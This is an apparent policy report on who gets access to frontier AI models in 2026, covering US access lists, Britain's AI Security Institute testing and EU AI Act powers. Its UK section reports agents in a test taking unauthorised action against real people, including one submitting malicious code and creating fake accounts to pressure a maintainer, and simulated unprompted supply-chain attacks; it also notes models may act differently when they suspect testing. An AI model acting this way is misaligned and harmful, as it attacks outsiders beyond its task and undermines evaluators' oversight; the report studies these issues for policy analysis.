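Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) pointed out that the White House had not explained how private companies could join Gold Eagle or how the clearinghouse would protect sensitive reports.

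### How the lists work in December 2026

Formally, organisations now apply to Anthropic for access, and Anthropic decides. Security teams apply for one of the three tiers it introduced in October, and Glasswing members are in the Specialized Access tier. By mid-November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* listed that model as open to vetted security teams and life scientists, who apply through separate programmes.

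Neither the October announcement nor the Mythos 5.2 page says that applicants need government approval. Officials may still be involved. In August, a month after CNBC's story, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) said the company was expanding Glasswing "in collaboration with our partners in the U.S. Government". It is not public whether officials see the applications or can reject them.

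OpenAI's cyber programme has relied on identity checks since April. The company said it wanted to "avoid arbitrarily deciding who gets access for legitimate use", CyberScoop reported. By June, only vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners had unrestricted access to its cyber models, according to Axios. GPT-5.6 has been on general sale since July, so it no longer has a list of approved customers.

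Executive Order 14409 also provides a "trusted partner" status for early access to models that pass the classified threshold. Axios had expected the framework to specify which partners would get early access, but it is unpublished, so companies cannot look up how to qualify. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

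A customer can also benefit from Mythos without being on any list. Since August, businesses on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security. They receive a description of each flaw and a suggested fix, but never give the model instructions directly. Anthropic reasons that most of the danger comes from users who can steer the model. This arrangement may be nearly as good as full access for a hospital that wants its software checked, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to find out what else the model can do.

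### Who is on the lists

In April, Anthropic named 11 outside launch partners out of about 50 organisations with access. In June it announced 150 more organisations without naming any, so it had publicly named only about one in twenty of the total. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) noted that the Financial Times had identified two others, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA.

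| Type of organisation | What is known | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Large firms | Ten Glasswing launch partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and JPMorganChase | Most firms added since, and the roughly 20 first customers for GPT-5.6 |
| Infrastructure operators | Power, water, healthcare and communications joined Glasswing in June | Names and numbers in each sector |
| US government agencies | Agencies, including the Pentagon, have used Mythos for security work | A full list, and their terms |
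| Universities | None among the named Glasswing partners | Whether any joined later |
| Non-profits | The Linux Foundation, and other groups that maintain widely used software | The names of the other groups |
| Foreign and international bodies | The June group came from more than 15 countries; NATO and ENISA reportedly have access | Most names, and OpenAI's international partners for GPT-5.6 |

The number of organisations with access at any one time is also uncertain. De Mooy's figure for August was about 100, half the number implied by Anthropic's June announcement. Some of the 150 may not yet have met the security requirements, and at first only the American organisations that Lutnick approved had regained access to Mythos 5.

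Anthropic said partners had sought assurances because they feared that attackers would target them. This is a reason to keep their names confidential, since a list of organisations with newly discovered, unrepaired flaws would be useful to a hacker. That risk doesn't explain the lack of totals by sector and country, because publishing them would not expose any organisation.

Anthropic has come closest to publishing a criterion. It said it chose the June group because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and it estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to choose defenders, but it excludes almost every university, since few maintain software that so many people depend on, and it would exclude independent evaluators for the same reason. Anthropic did say that later expansions would prioritize safety testers,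 along with infrastructure providers and maintainers of critical open-source software.

The government has published no criteria for any of its decisions about customers. An organisation that officials rejected for GPT-5.6 would have had no way to learn why, and might never have known that OpenAI had proposed it.

### The head start for defenders

One argument for a limited list is that giving a model like Mythos Preview first to the people who maintain important software lets them repair the worst flaws before attackers have the same tool. They need the head start because such a model can find flaws much faster than people can fix them. In June, Anthropic expected that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards.

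Glasswing's early results support this. In the first two months, its partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic counted these itself, but the flaws it described in detail in April were real, and the software's maintainers fixed them.

After a vendor finds and repairs a flaw, customers still have to install the repair. Once the vendor discloses the flaw, attackers can study it and target anyone who has not updated. Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows, according to Anthropic findings reported by Axios. A useful head start therefore has to last long enough for vendors to find and repair flaws and for users to install the repairs.

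The strongest candidates for early access are organisations that can repair software everyone else uses, and many of those added in June were of this type. A company that writes an operating system can protect millions of other organisations with one repair, while a bank mostly protects itself and its customers. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and patching flaws, so a partner that only finds more of them adds to the backlog.

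Two hundred organisations are still very few. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if the number were only 200,000, Glasswing would have reached 0.1% of them.

The head start also ends when attackers get a comparable model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in mid-July, about 14 weeks after Glasswing began, and CNBC reported that the model had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. But in the government testers' results, it scored little more than half as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Defenders still had a lead in hacking skills, though it was probably shrinking faster than Anthropic had predicted.

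The argument works well for Mythos Preview, which partners had for months before the public could buy anything similar. It hardly works for GPT-5.6, because twenty customers could not have repaired much in 13 days and officials said they were concerned about the model's safeguards. A small preview limits the damage if those safeguards fail. That is a fair reason to start with customers whose identity is certain, but a weaker reason for officials to judge each customer, since OpenAI could have checked identities against a published standard.

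### The advantage for those chosen

Early access is also worth money. Glasswing's terms limited its commercial value by allowing partners to use Mythos Preview only for security work, but CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell protection against hackers, and their competitors outside the programme had to do without the model. After the period of free credits, partners paid $25 per million tokens of input (a token is a short piece of text) and $125 per million of output. That is two and a half times the public price of Fable 5.1, according to prices Axios reported in September, so a small non-profit might struggle to pay even if it were given access.

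OpenAI announced no similar limit on the use of GPT-5.6, and its preview customers could use the models through its general API and its coding tool, Codex. Having a better coding model for thirteen days is a small advantage, but regular head starts would add up. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 around the start of September and Fable 5.2 by mid-November, about 80 days apart on average. If favoured customers received each version 30 days before everyone else, they would have a better model than their competitors for more than a third of the time.

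Developers are not neutral either when they choose alone. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services, were Glasswing launch partners. Government approval could correct a company's favouritism towards its business partners, but it could also introduce political or other favouritism. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot distinguish a security judgment from a favour. Lori Trahan, the Democratic congresswoman behind the FRONTIER Act, objected that appointees were choosing company by company with "No law. No process. No oversight", AsiaOne reported.

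Anthropic's move to applications helps here, because an organisation that nobody thought to invite can at least apply. It would help more if the company published how many applicants it accepts and why it rejects the rest.

### A split among the president's technology allies

The GPT-5.6 request divided people who had supported Trump's AI policy. David Sacks, Trump's former White House AI adviser, who still co-leads his council of science and technology advisers, wrote that the president had been right to treat AI as a race that America would win by being pro-innovation. "We deviate from that strategy at our peril," he added, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. Two weeks earlier, Sacks had defended the order against Anthropic. He also said on a podcast that there was "some truth" in Anthropic's warnings about Mythos. He objected to the burden of restrictions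 that foreign competitors would ignore, and he repeated this objection in July when Kimi K3 appeared.

Dean Ball, another former AI adviser to the administration, objected to the method. He said the country had been under an "informal" licensing regime with "no consistent rules" since Mythos, Roytburg and Nolan reported.

Business leaders were divided as well. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, told Axios that AI had advanced quickly because developers kept overtaking one another, and he called the change one of the most important in the industry in four years. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky thought government-controlled delays could lower the value of AI companies. Dan Shipper, chief executive of the AI subscription company Every, called the government's involvement "actually super important", provided it balanced safety with broad access. Mark Pincus, who has invested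 in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but complained of a "moving target". The AI entrepreneur Siméon Campos warned that developers might respond to clear rules by tuning their models to stay just under a published benchmark.

Sacks's argument about the race is stronger against the treatment of GPT-5.6 than against Glasswing, which Anthropic chose to limit. A short customer list does not stop a developer from training its next model, but it reduces the income that pays for that training and may send customers elsewhere. Axios noted that Chinese models had risen to several of the top places on OpenRouter, which offers models from many developers, but it linked the rise to users' efforts to cut costs. The rise is therefore weak evidence that government approvals were driving customers away.

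## Britain's AI Security Institute and the "US first" request

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) until the US government had tested them. The institute had been testing models before release since early 2024 at the latest, but it had no legal right to access them. Seventeen days after the request became public, a British newspaper reported that Washington had dropped it.

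### Access without a legal right

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up the institute in November 2023. It is now part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to Jones's *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026). Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) notes that Bloomberg has called it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. Comparisons with CAISI by the Associated Press and Transformer imply that the institute's budget is roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco, according to the list of posts on its website.

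No British law requires a developer to show the institute an unreleased model. When a company cooperates, specialists look for weaknesses in its safeguards. The UK government says the findings help companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions" and that they also go to national security partners and other countries. The institute publishes many of its results, which has mattered more since June, when CAISI largely stopped reporting on unreleased American models.

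### Two attempts at measuring Mythos Preview

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale in April, most people had to rely on the company's account of how dangerous it was. UK AISI had early access and could check that account itself. The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out that the institute had run the same cyber tests since 2023, so it could compare the model directly with earlier ones.

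UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, the model had to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

Those tasks test one skill at a time, while a real attack links many steps across several machines. The institute therefore also used a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising attacks. In its range "The Last Ones", models attempt a 32-step attack on a company network, the same attack Kimi K3 later faced. Mythos Preview had up to 100 million tokens for each attempt. It was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

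Because nobody was defending the network, the institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended companies. This finding was narrower than much of the alarm in April suggested. The model also failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the test showed little about how well it could attack industrial systems.

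The institute later received a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in development. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. With only ten attempts each, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck, but the first success on Cooling Tower is harder to dismiss. A tester who sees only one early version may well underestimate the capabilities of the version that customers receive.

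### An accident in July and a test of GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI's work has also gone wrong. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cyber evaluation in which AI agents had attacked real targets. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had given the agents access to the open internet and turned off some of their safety filters to find out what they could do if misused.

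The institute had run the exercise 122 times with several models, and in ten runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The institute wrote in a follow-up study in October that nobody was harmed (AISI, 2026).

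The accident raised the question of whether a model will attack outsiders without being told to, which capability tests do not answer. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra for this before OpenAI released the model on 3 September. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how it did so safely. The researchers used Petri, a tool in which other language models simulate the entire outside world, so every website, account and software project GPT-6 Astra encountered was imaginary. They gave the model an ordinary cyber exercise and switched off the filters that would normally block such attacks.

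GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of the UK AISI's simulations (Constantin, 2026). In a supply-chain attack, a hacker tampers with software that the real target relies on. The model created fake identities and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 misbehaved less often. The figure does not predict how the product on sale will behave, since that version has its filters on. A model may also act differently if it suspects that it is in a simulation.

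The hacking tests under Executive Order 14409 do not show whether a model attacks outsiders unprompted. The British test examined that behavior, and its results were public.

### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 at the start of September without giving it to UK AISI. This was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). The Financial Times broke the story. Anthropic's launch announcement said the model was available only to "a set of US organisations" and that the company was working with the US government to add others in the US and abroad.

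OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra that same week. The Cabinet Office responded to the Mythos story by saying the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described fears among others in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models in future.

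Politico supplied a possible explanation on 24 September, when it reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models. Asked to justify the request, the official said, "Because they're American companies", and added that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

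That last claim is only partly consistent with the record. UK AISI tested Mythos Preview in the spring, Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch and GPT-6 Astra before 3 September. American testers may have gone first each time, which would mean the policy was old and had done Britain little harm. But a policy that still let Britain test before release would not explain why the institute did not test Mythos 5.1 at all.

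It is also unclear whether the request caused Anthropic's decision. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that it did. Politico said only that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, according to Stan. The model came out about three weeks before the request became public, so the request could have caused the decision only if officials had made it privately beforehand. That is plausible, because Anthropic was already consulting the government about who could use Mythos 5.1.

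Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that it did not have access to Anthropic's model.

Two days before Politico's story, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Opus 5.5 was the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted to UK AISI. By the time the story ran, any British customer could use all three models. The institute could too, but only with the same safeguards as the public, unless the companies gave it a special version.

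### The October reversal

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had changed its mind. According to Butcher's summary of the story, Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied privately, and UK AISI could again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The September reports had not mentioned Google DeepMind.

A British official had confirmed the request, but the evidence for the reversal is weaker. Reuters attributed the news entirely to The Telegraph, and The Straits Times noted that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions. British ministers had reason to present the outcome as a success. The institute's testing since then is better evidence than either government's account.

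As of 26 October, the institute's website listed no post devoted to Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5.5. It may still have tested them, since it doesn't publish everything it finds. On 1 December it published a major test of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released in mid-November. The institute tested it alongside GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, all with their cyber safeguards disabled, so OpenAI was clearly cooperating by then and may never have stopped.

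The test used a new range called Zero Energy, the hardest the institute has built. Designers had planted a way into its earlier ranges. For Zero Energy, security specialists reviewed the design as they would a real company's, and nobody deliberately left a route to a successful attack, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the institute's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke in on every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

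GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 also notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup mistake gave the model a head start. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

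The Zero Energy results appeared about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale, so they don't show whether the institute had the model before launch. A day later, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) drew on "our pre-deployment testing". That testing may have happened before September, but the institute evidently still treats it as part of its work.

There is less evidence that British testers have regained access to Anthropic's models. The institute named only OpenAI models in its Zero Energy results, although Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 by then. It wrote that it expected to test models from other companies in the future. The October reversal therefore appears to apply to OpenAI's models, but there is not yet proof that it applies to Anthropic's.

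### How 45 days divide between two testers

For the second tester, "US first" is mainly a question of time rather than rank. Suppose a developer finishes a model 45 days before release and is willing to show it to both governments, and the American testers use the full 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows.

The American testers have 30 days whether UK AISI works after them or in parallel. UK AISI has 15 days if it starts after them, on day 31, and all 45 if it starts on day 1.

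Suppose also that Anthropic or OpenAI needs the last ten days to repair safeguards and check the repairs. The ten days come out of the second tester's share:

| Arrangement | Days for US testers | Days for UK testers | UK days left if repairs take the last ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence, with a full US window | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| In sequence, but US testers finish in ten days | 10 | 35 | 25 |
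| In parallel from the first day | 30 | 45 | 35 |

With a full American window, the British testers' useful time falls from 35 days to five. Fifteen calendar days contain at most 11 working days, fewer than the 20 in the European Union's code of practice. To give British testers 20 working days after a full American window, the developer would have to hold the model back for 58 days, without allowing any time for repairs. Few companies in a close race would wait that long, so the second tester would probably lose time. If a developer allowed only 30 days, a full American window would leave British testers no time at all.

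The second row shows that letting the Americans go first does limited damage by itself. If American officials finished in ten days and promptly told the companies, UK AISI would keep most of its time. The September reports mentioned no deadline, so the institute could not plan around one.

Testing in sequence lets the second team work on a later version of the model, which mattered with Mythos Preview, and concentrate on what the first team missed. But a developer can also give an updated version to a team testing in parallel, and two teams that find the same flaw independently provide better evidence than one team checking the other's findings.

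Parallel testing is more work for the developer's staff, who must support two groups at once, but it has worked before. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together, and that autumn and winter they jointly evaluated Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In July 2026, during the disputes over access, they published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

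### Securing American systems first

The United States has a serious reason for its request. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. With the right tools, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A government that learns this will want to repair its own networks before anyone else can use the model.

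Keeping the model from British testers does little to help with those repairs. UK AISI mostly attacks networks it has built itself, and it can use a model that stays on the developer's servers. If it discovered a flaw in software that American agencies rely on, an early report would help them fix it. British agencies depend on much of the same software and would also want it fixed quickly.

In the July accident, a model with its filters off got from a British government test onto the open internet and attacked strangers. This is a better argument for caution than the one the official gave, because every additional test site creates another chance of such an accident. But American developers and their contractors have had similar accidents, so it supports the case for safer test environments in both countries. The institute published an account of its own security improvements on 1 October.

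Washington's reason also fits some models better than others. It makes sense for Mythos 5.1, which only selected American organisations could use, but hardly for Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol once they were on general sale, because anyone probing American networks could then buy them. Only the version without filters was left to protect. Anthropic had also worked with the US government in June before extending Mythos Preview to organisations in more than 15 countries. It is hard to see why a friendly government's testers posed a greater danger than those organisations.

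A short American head start on models with exceptional hacking skills would be defensible if it had a fixed end and applied only to the version without safeguards. An open-ended request covering every new model goes much further than the stated reason requires.

### Two foreign permissions

British testers now need permission from the company and, in effect, from Washington. Either can refuse without giving a reason, and the institute can't appeal. Anthropic left the institute out of its testing of Mythos 5.1 without saying whether the decision was its own. A minister's private lobbying reportedly solved the problem in October, which shows that Britain has influence but that its access depends on who is in office and how well they get on.

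If it lost both permissions, the institute could still test open-weight models. In July it found that two leading ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. But the institute had to test closed models to make that comparison, and if it had to wait for open models to catch up, the NCSC would get its warnings months later.

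Parliament could make testing by UK AISI a condition of selling a frontier model in Britain. This would remove the company's discretion over whether to submit products such as Opus 5.5 for testing. The requirement would not apply to a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering to British customers. It also would not protect the institute from a binding American export order like the one of 12 June. A company that could not comply with both the British law and an American order would probably stop selling the model in Britain.

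The remaining option is an agreement with Washington, which could set the day British testing starts and the longest delay American officials may impose. The two countries' institutes already had an agreement to share access to models, signed in April 2024, but it did not prevent the September request.

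## Access for the European Union and other governments

European Union law lets officials demand access to an advanced AI model and fine a developer that refuses, while Britain's testers depend on permission. But the companies behind the leading models are American. They can keep a new model off the European market, in which case the law may not apply to it, and the US government can stop them from sending it to Europe.

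### What the Commission may demand

The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's 2024 AI Act. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models have the strictest duties and must address risks of large-scale harm such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.

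The office can first ask for documents. If they don't show whether a developer is following the rules, or if the office wants to investigate a large-scale risk, it can test the model itself. *Article 92*, which sets out this power, requires each request for access to state its legal basis, its reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing, which can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. According to RUSI, the main contrast with Executive Order 14409 is that the EU's powers are published while the American threshold is classified.

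The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) then set out detailed rules, which took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission may ask for a model's source code, its weights and the servers it runs on. It may also ask to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs, and for every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission therefore has a legal claim to deeper access than independent testers have had.

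The Commission can also make a developer switch off logging of what the testers do. A company that can read the testers' questions learns what they are looking for and could train the model to do better on those questions.

Outside experts may run the tests on the Commission's behalf. When it judges their independence, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This rule may count against the most experienced candidates, since groups that test unreleased models usually sign contracts with the developers. The Commission can instead appoint members of its scientific panel of 60 experts, most of whom work in academia, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

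The European Commission's AI Office has few people for this work. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that about 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety.

### Whether the law reaches an unreleased model

The Act applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for use in the EU for the first time in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays. A free preview for a bank in Frankfurt would probably qualify, even if the public could not use the model, but a preview for American companies alone would not. A developer that wants to avoid the regulator therefore has a reason to leave Europeans out of its previews. RUSI notes that developers are already reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator.

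Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a developer puts a model on the market or into service, so it covers a model still in training. Article 2(6) exempts models that a developer builds and uses only for scientific research.

The harder case is a finished model that a company uses internally for months without selling it. Pistillo (2025), who works for the evaluator Apollo Research, calls it an open question whether the Act covers this, but argues in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that it mostly does. The Act covers AI systems that a developer puts into service, which by definition includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". To be useful inside a company, a model usually has to become part of a larger system that lets it run code or use other tools. Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages that precede the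 Act's articles, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into such a system and puts the system into service. On this reading, the exemption for testing ends when the company's European staff start using the model for their work.

Pistillo argues that a company whose staff use a model for research would not always be exempt, because the Act separates scientific research from research aimed at a product. To tell the two apart, he draws on EU chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and treats work to develop or scale up a product as product research. By analogy, a small model trained to show how deception arises would be exempt, but a model that helps to build the company's next product would not. He concedes that scale is an uncertain guide, since the particle physics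 laboratory CERN does pure science on an enormous scale.

Parts of the Act also weigh against Pistillo's reading. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97 itself exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, although it adds that models with systemic risk should always remain subject to the relevant duties. Pistillo's reading is plausible for a model that staff in Dublin use every day, but much weaker for one that only engineers in San Francisco use.

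| Where the model stands | Can the Commission demand access? |
|---|---|
| In training or first tests | Probably not, because of the testing exemption |
| Finished, used only by staff in the United States | Probably not |
| Finished, used by staff in the EU | Disputed |
| In preview with chosen customers in the EU | Probably |
| On general sale in the EU | Yes |

Once a model is on sale in Europe, its developer's duties cover its whole life, including development before launch. The Commission can therefore ask after launch how the company tested it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers that sign the EU's code of practice must also write a safety framework before release and decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before they go ahead.

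Fable 5 is harder to classify in the table because it is on sale in Europe and shares its underlying model with Mythos 5. The Act's duties apply to the model, and the developer may not keep restrictions that would seriously hamper a test. The Commission could therefore argue that it is entitled to access Fable 5 without its filters, which would be nearly the same as accessing Mythos 5.

### The first dispute over the testing exemption

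The exemption became a practical question in the summer of 2026, after the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face and a similar incident in which an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the first requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

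Lawyers objected that both incidents happened during testing, which the Act exempts. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Article 2(8) protects testing before a model reaches the market, so the companies have a stronger defence if they were testing unreleased models than if the models were already on sale in Europe.

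Stanciuc reports that formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. In early December, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies, so it had not yet used its power to test a model in these cases.

### How ENISA obtained Mythos 5

The EU negotiated its first confirmed access to Mythos 5, which went to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA helps European countries defend their networks and does not regulate AI developers.

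The EU negotiated for about five months to get access to Claude Mythos 5, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU access in early June, and that the EU lost it days later because of the American export order. On 10 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA had the model and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The EU got access three months after the first selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

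The export order accounts for only a small part of that delay. Of the 93 days between the launch of Mythos 5 and the Commission's announcement, the order was in force for 18, and another 72 passed after Washington lifted it. During the summer the two sides were negotiating how far ENISA could use the model, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). Anthropic was also still consulting American officials about its foreign partners, so caution by government or by Anthropic could have caused the wait.

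The terms of access are not public. Regnier's statement mentioned ENISA but not the AI Office, the European Central Bank or the cyber agencies of individual countries. ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released at the start of September, so it began testing an older version than the one selected American organisations were already using. OpenAI was quicker, and ENISA had GPT-6 Astra by 10 September, a week after its release.

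While they waited, European officials could use Fable 5 like any other customer from 1 July. But its filters redirect cyber requests to an older model, so a hacking test would largely have measured that older model. Officials could read Britain's published results for Mythos Preview, but without access to the newer model, they could not test it against copies of their own networks or check its safeguards in European languages.

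The AI Office's new powers may have helped the negotiations. ENISA got access 39 days after the powers took effect, and Virkkunen had said in advance that access would become mandatory "where necessary". However, Regnier credited "constructive engagement", and there is no public sign that the Commission threatened Anthropic. The powers could also have made the company more cautious. ENISA supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office, so Anthropic had reason to ask who would see the agency's findings.

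If Anthropic had refused, the Commission's most drastic measure, keeping a model off the market, would have been of little use. The Commission can do this in urgent cases if it makes a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act. A ban would hurt sales of Fable 5, but it could not make Anthropic supply a model it was already withholding from Europe. Fines give the Commission more leverage over a company with many European customers, if the Act covers the model.

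A new American export order would be harder to overcome. Giving a Commission official the weights of a controlled model would be an export even on the narrowest reading of American law. If the Commission demanded the weights, the developer would have to disobey either the Commission or the US government.

### Japan, South Korea and Singapore

Most other governments have neither a leading developer nor a market as large as the EU's. Some have made agreements with companies instead. In October 2025, Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation with Japan's AI Safety Institute on methods of evaluating AI. Such an agreement gives the institute a working relationship with the company but doesn't entitle it to access the company's next model.

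Since January 2026, South Korea's AI Basic Act has required developers of very large models to assess and reduce the models' risks and report the results to the government. Officials can obtain these reports more easily than the model itself, but a company's account of its own work is much harder to check.

Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, lists three possible causes of the June order in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, without endorsing any of them. One is Anthropic's dealings with a South Korean telecommunications company. If that was the cause, a company in an allied country can lose access because American officials distrust it, even when the developer has accepted it as a partner.

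RUSI notes that Singapore has reduced its dependence on American developers by building its national AI programme on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Singapore can inspect and adapt these models without asking an American developer, but it still relies on a foreign company for new ones.

In June, the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most capable models. Chatham House warns that a scheme for certain countries would increase fears of a security gap between countries with access and those without. European leaders also met Amodei and other AI executives at the summit, but according to RUSI they did not discuss the export order or reach a firm conclusion on access.

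### What the network of AI institutes can share

Ten governments, including those of the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and the EU, set up an international network of AI institutes in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members compare methods, write test questions in different languages and run joint exercises. The first exercise used Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta that every member could run for itself.

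The network's institutes cannot simply share a closed model with one another, because each gets access through its own agreement with the developer. Membership of the network does not entitle an institute to use another's access. An institute with access could run a partner's questions and send back the scores, if the developer and its own government agreed. This way, South Korean officials might learn whether a model's safeguards work in Korean. They could not follow up a surprising answer themselves and would have to trust the institute that ran the test.

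Secrecy limits even this arrangement, because a partner can make little use of a score on a classified test if it cannot learn what the test measured. Chatham House argues that shutting out foreign institutes weakens the evidence that countries would need in a shared emergency, such as an AI-enabled financial crash.

### China's registration before public launch

China's government also reviews AI services before launch, but mainly for the content they provide to the public. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Hundreds of services have registered.

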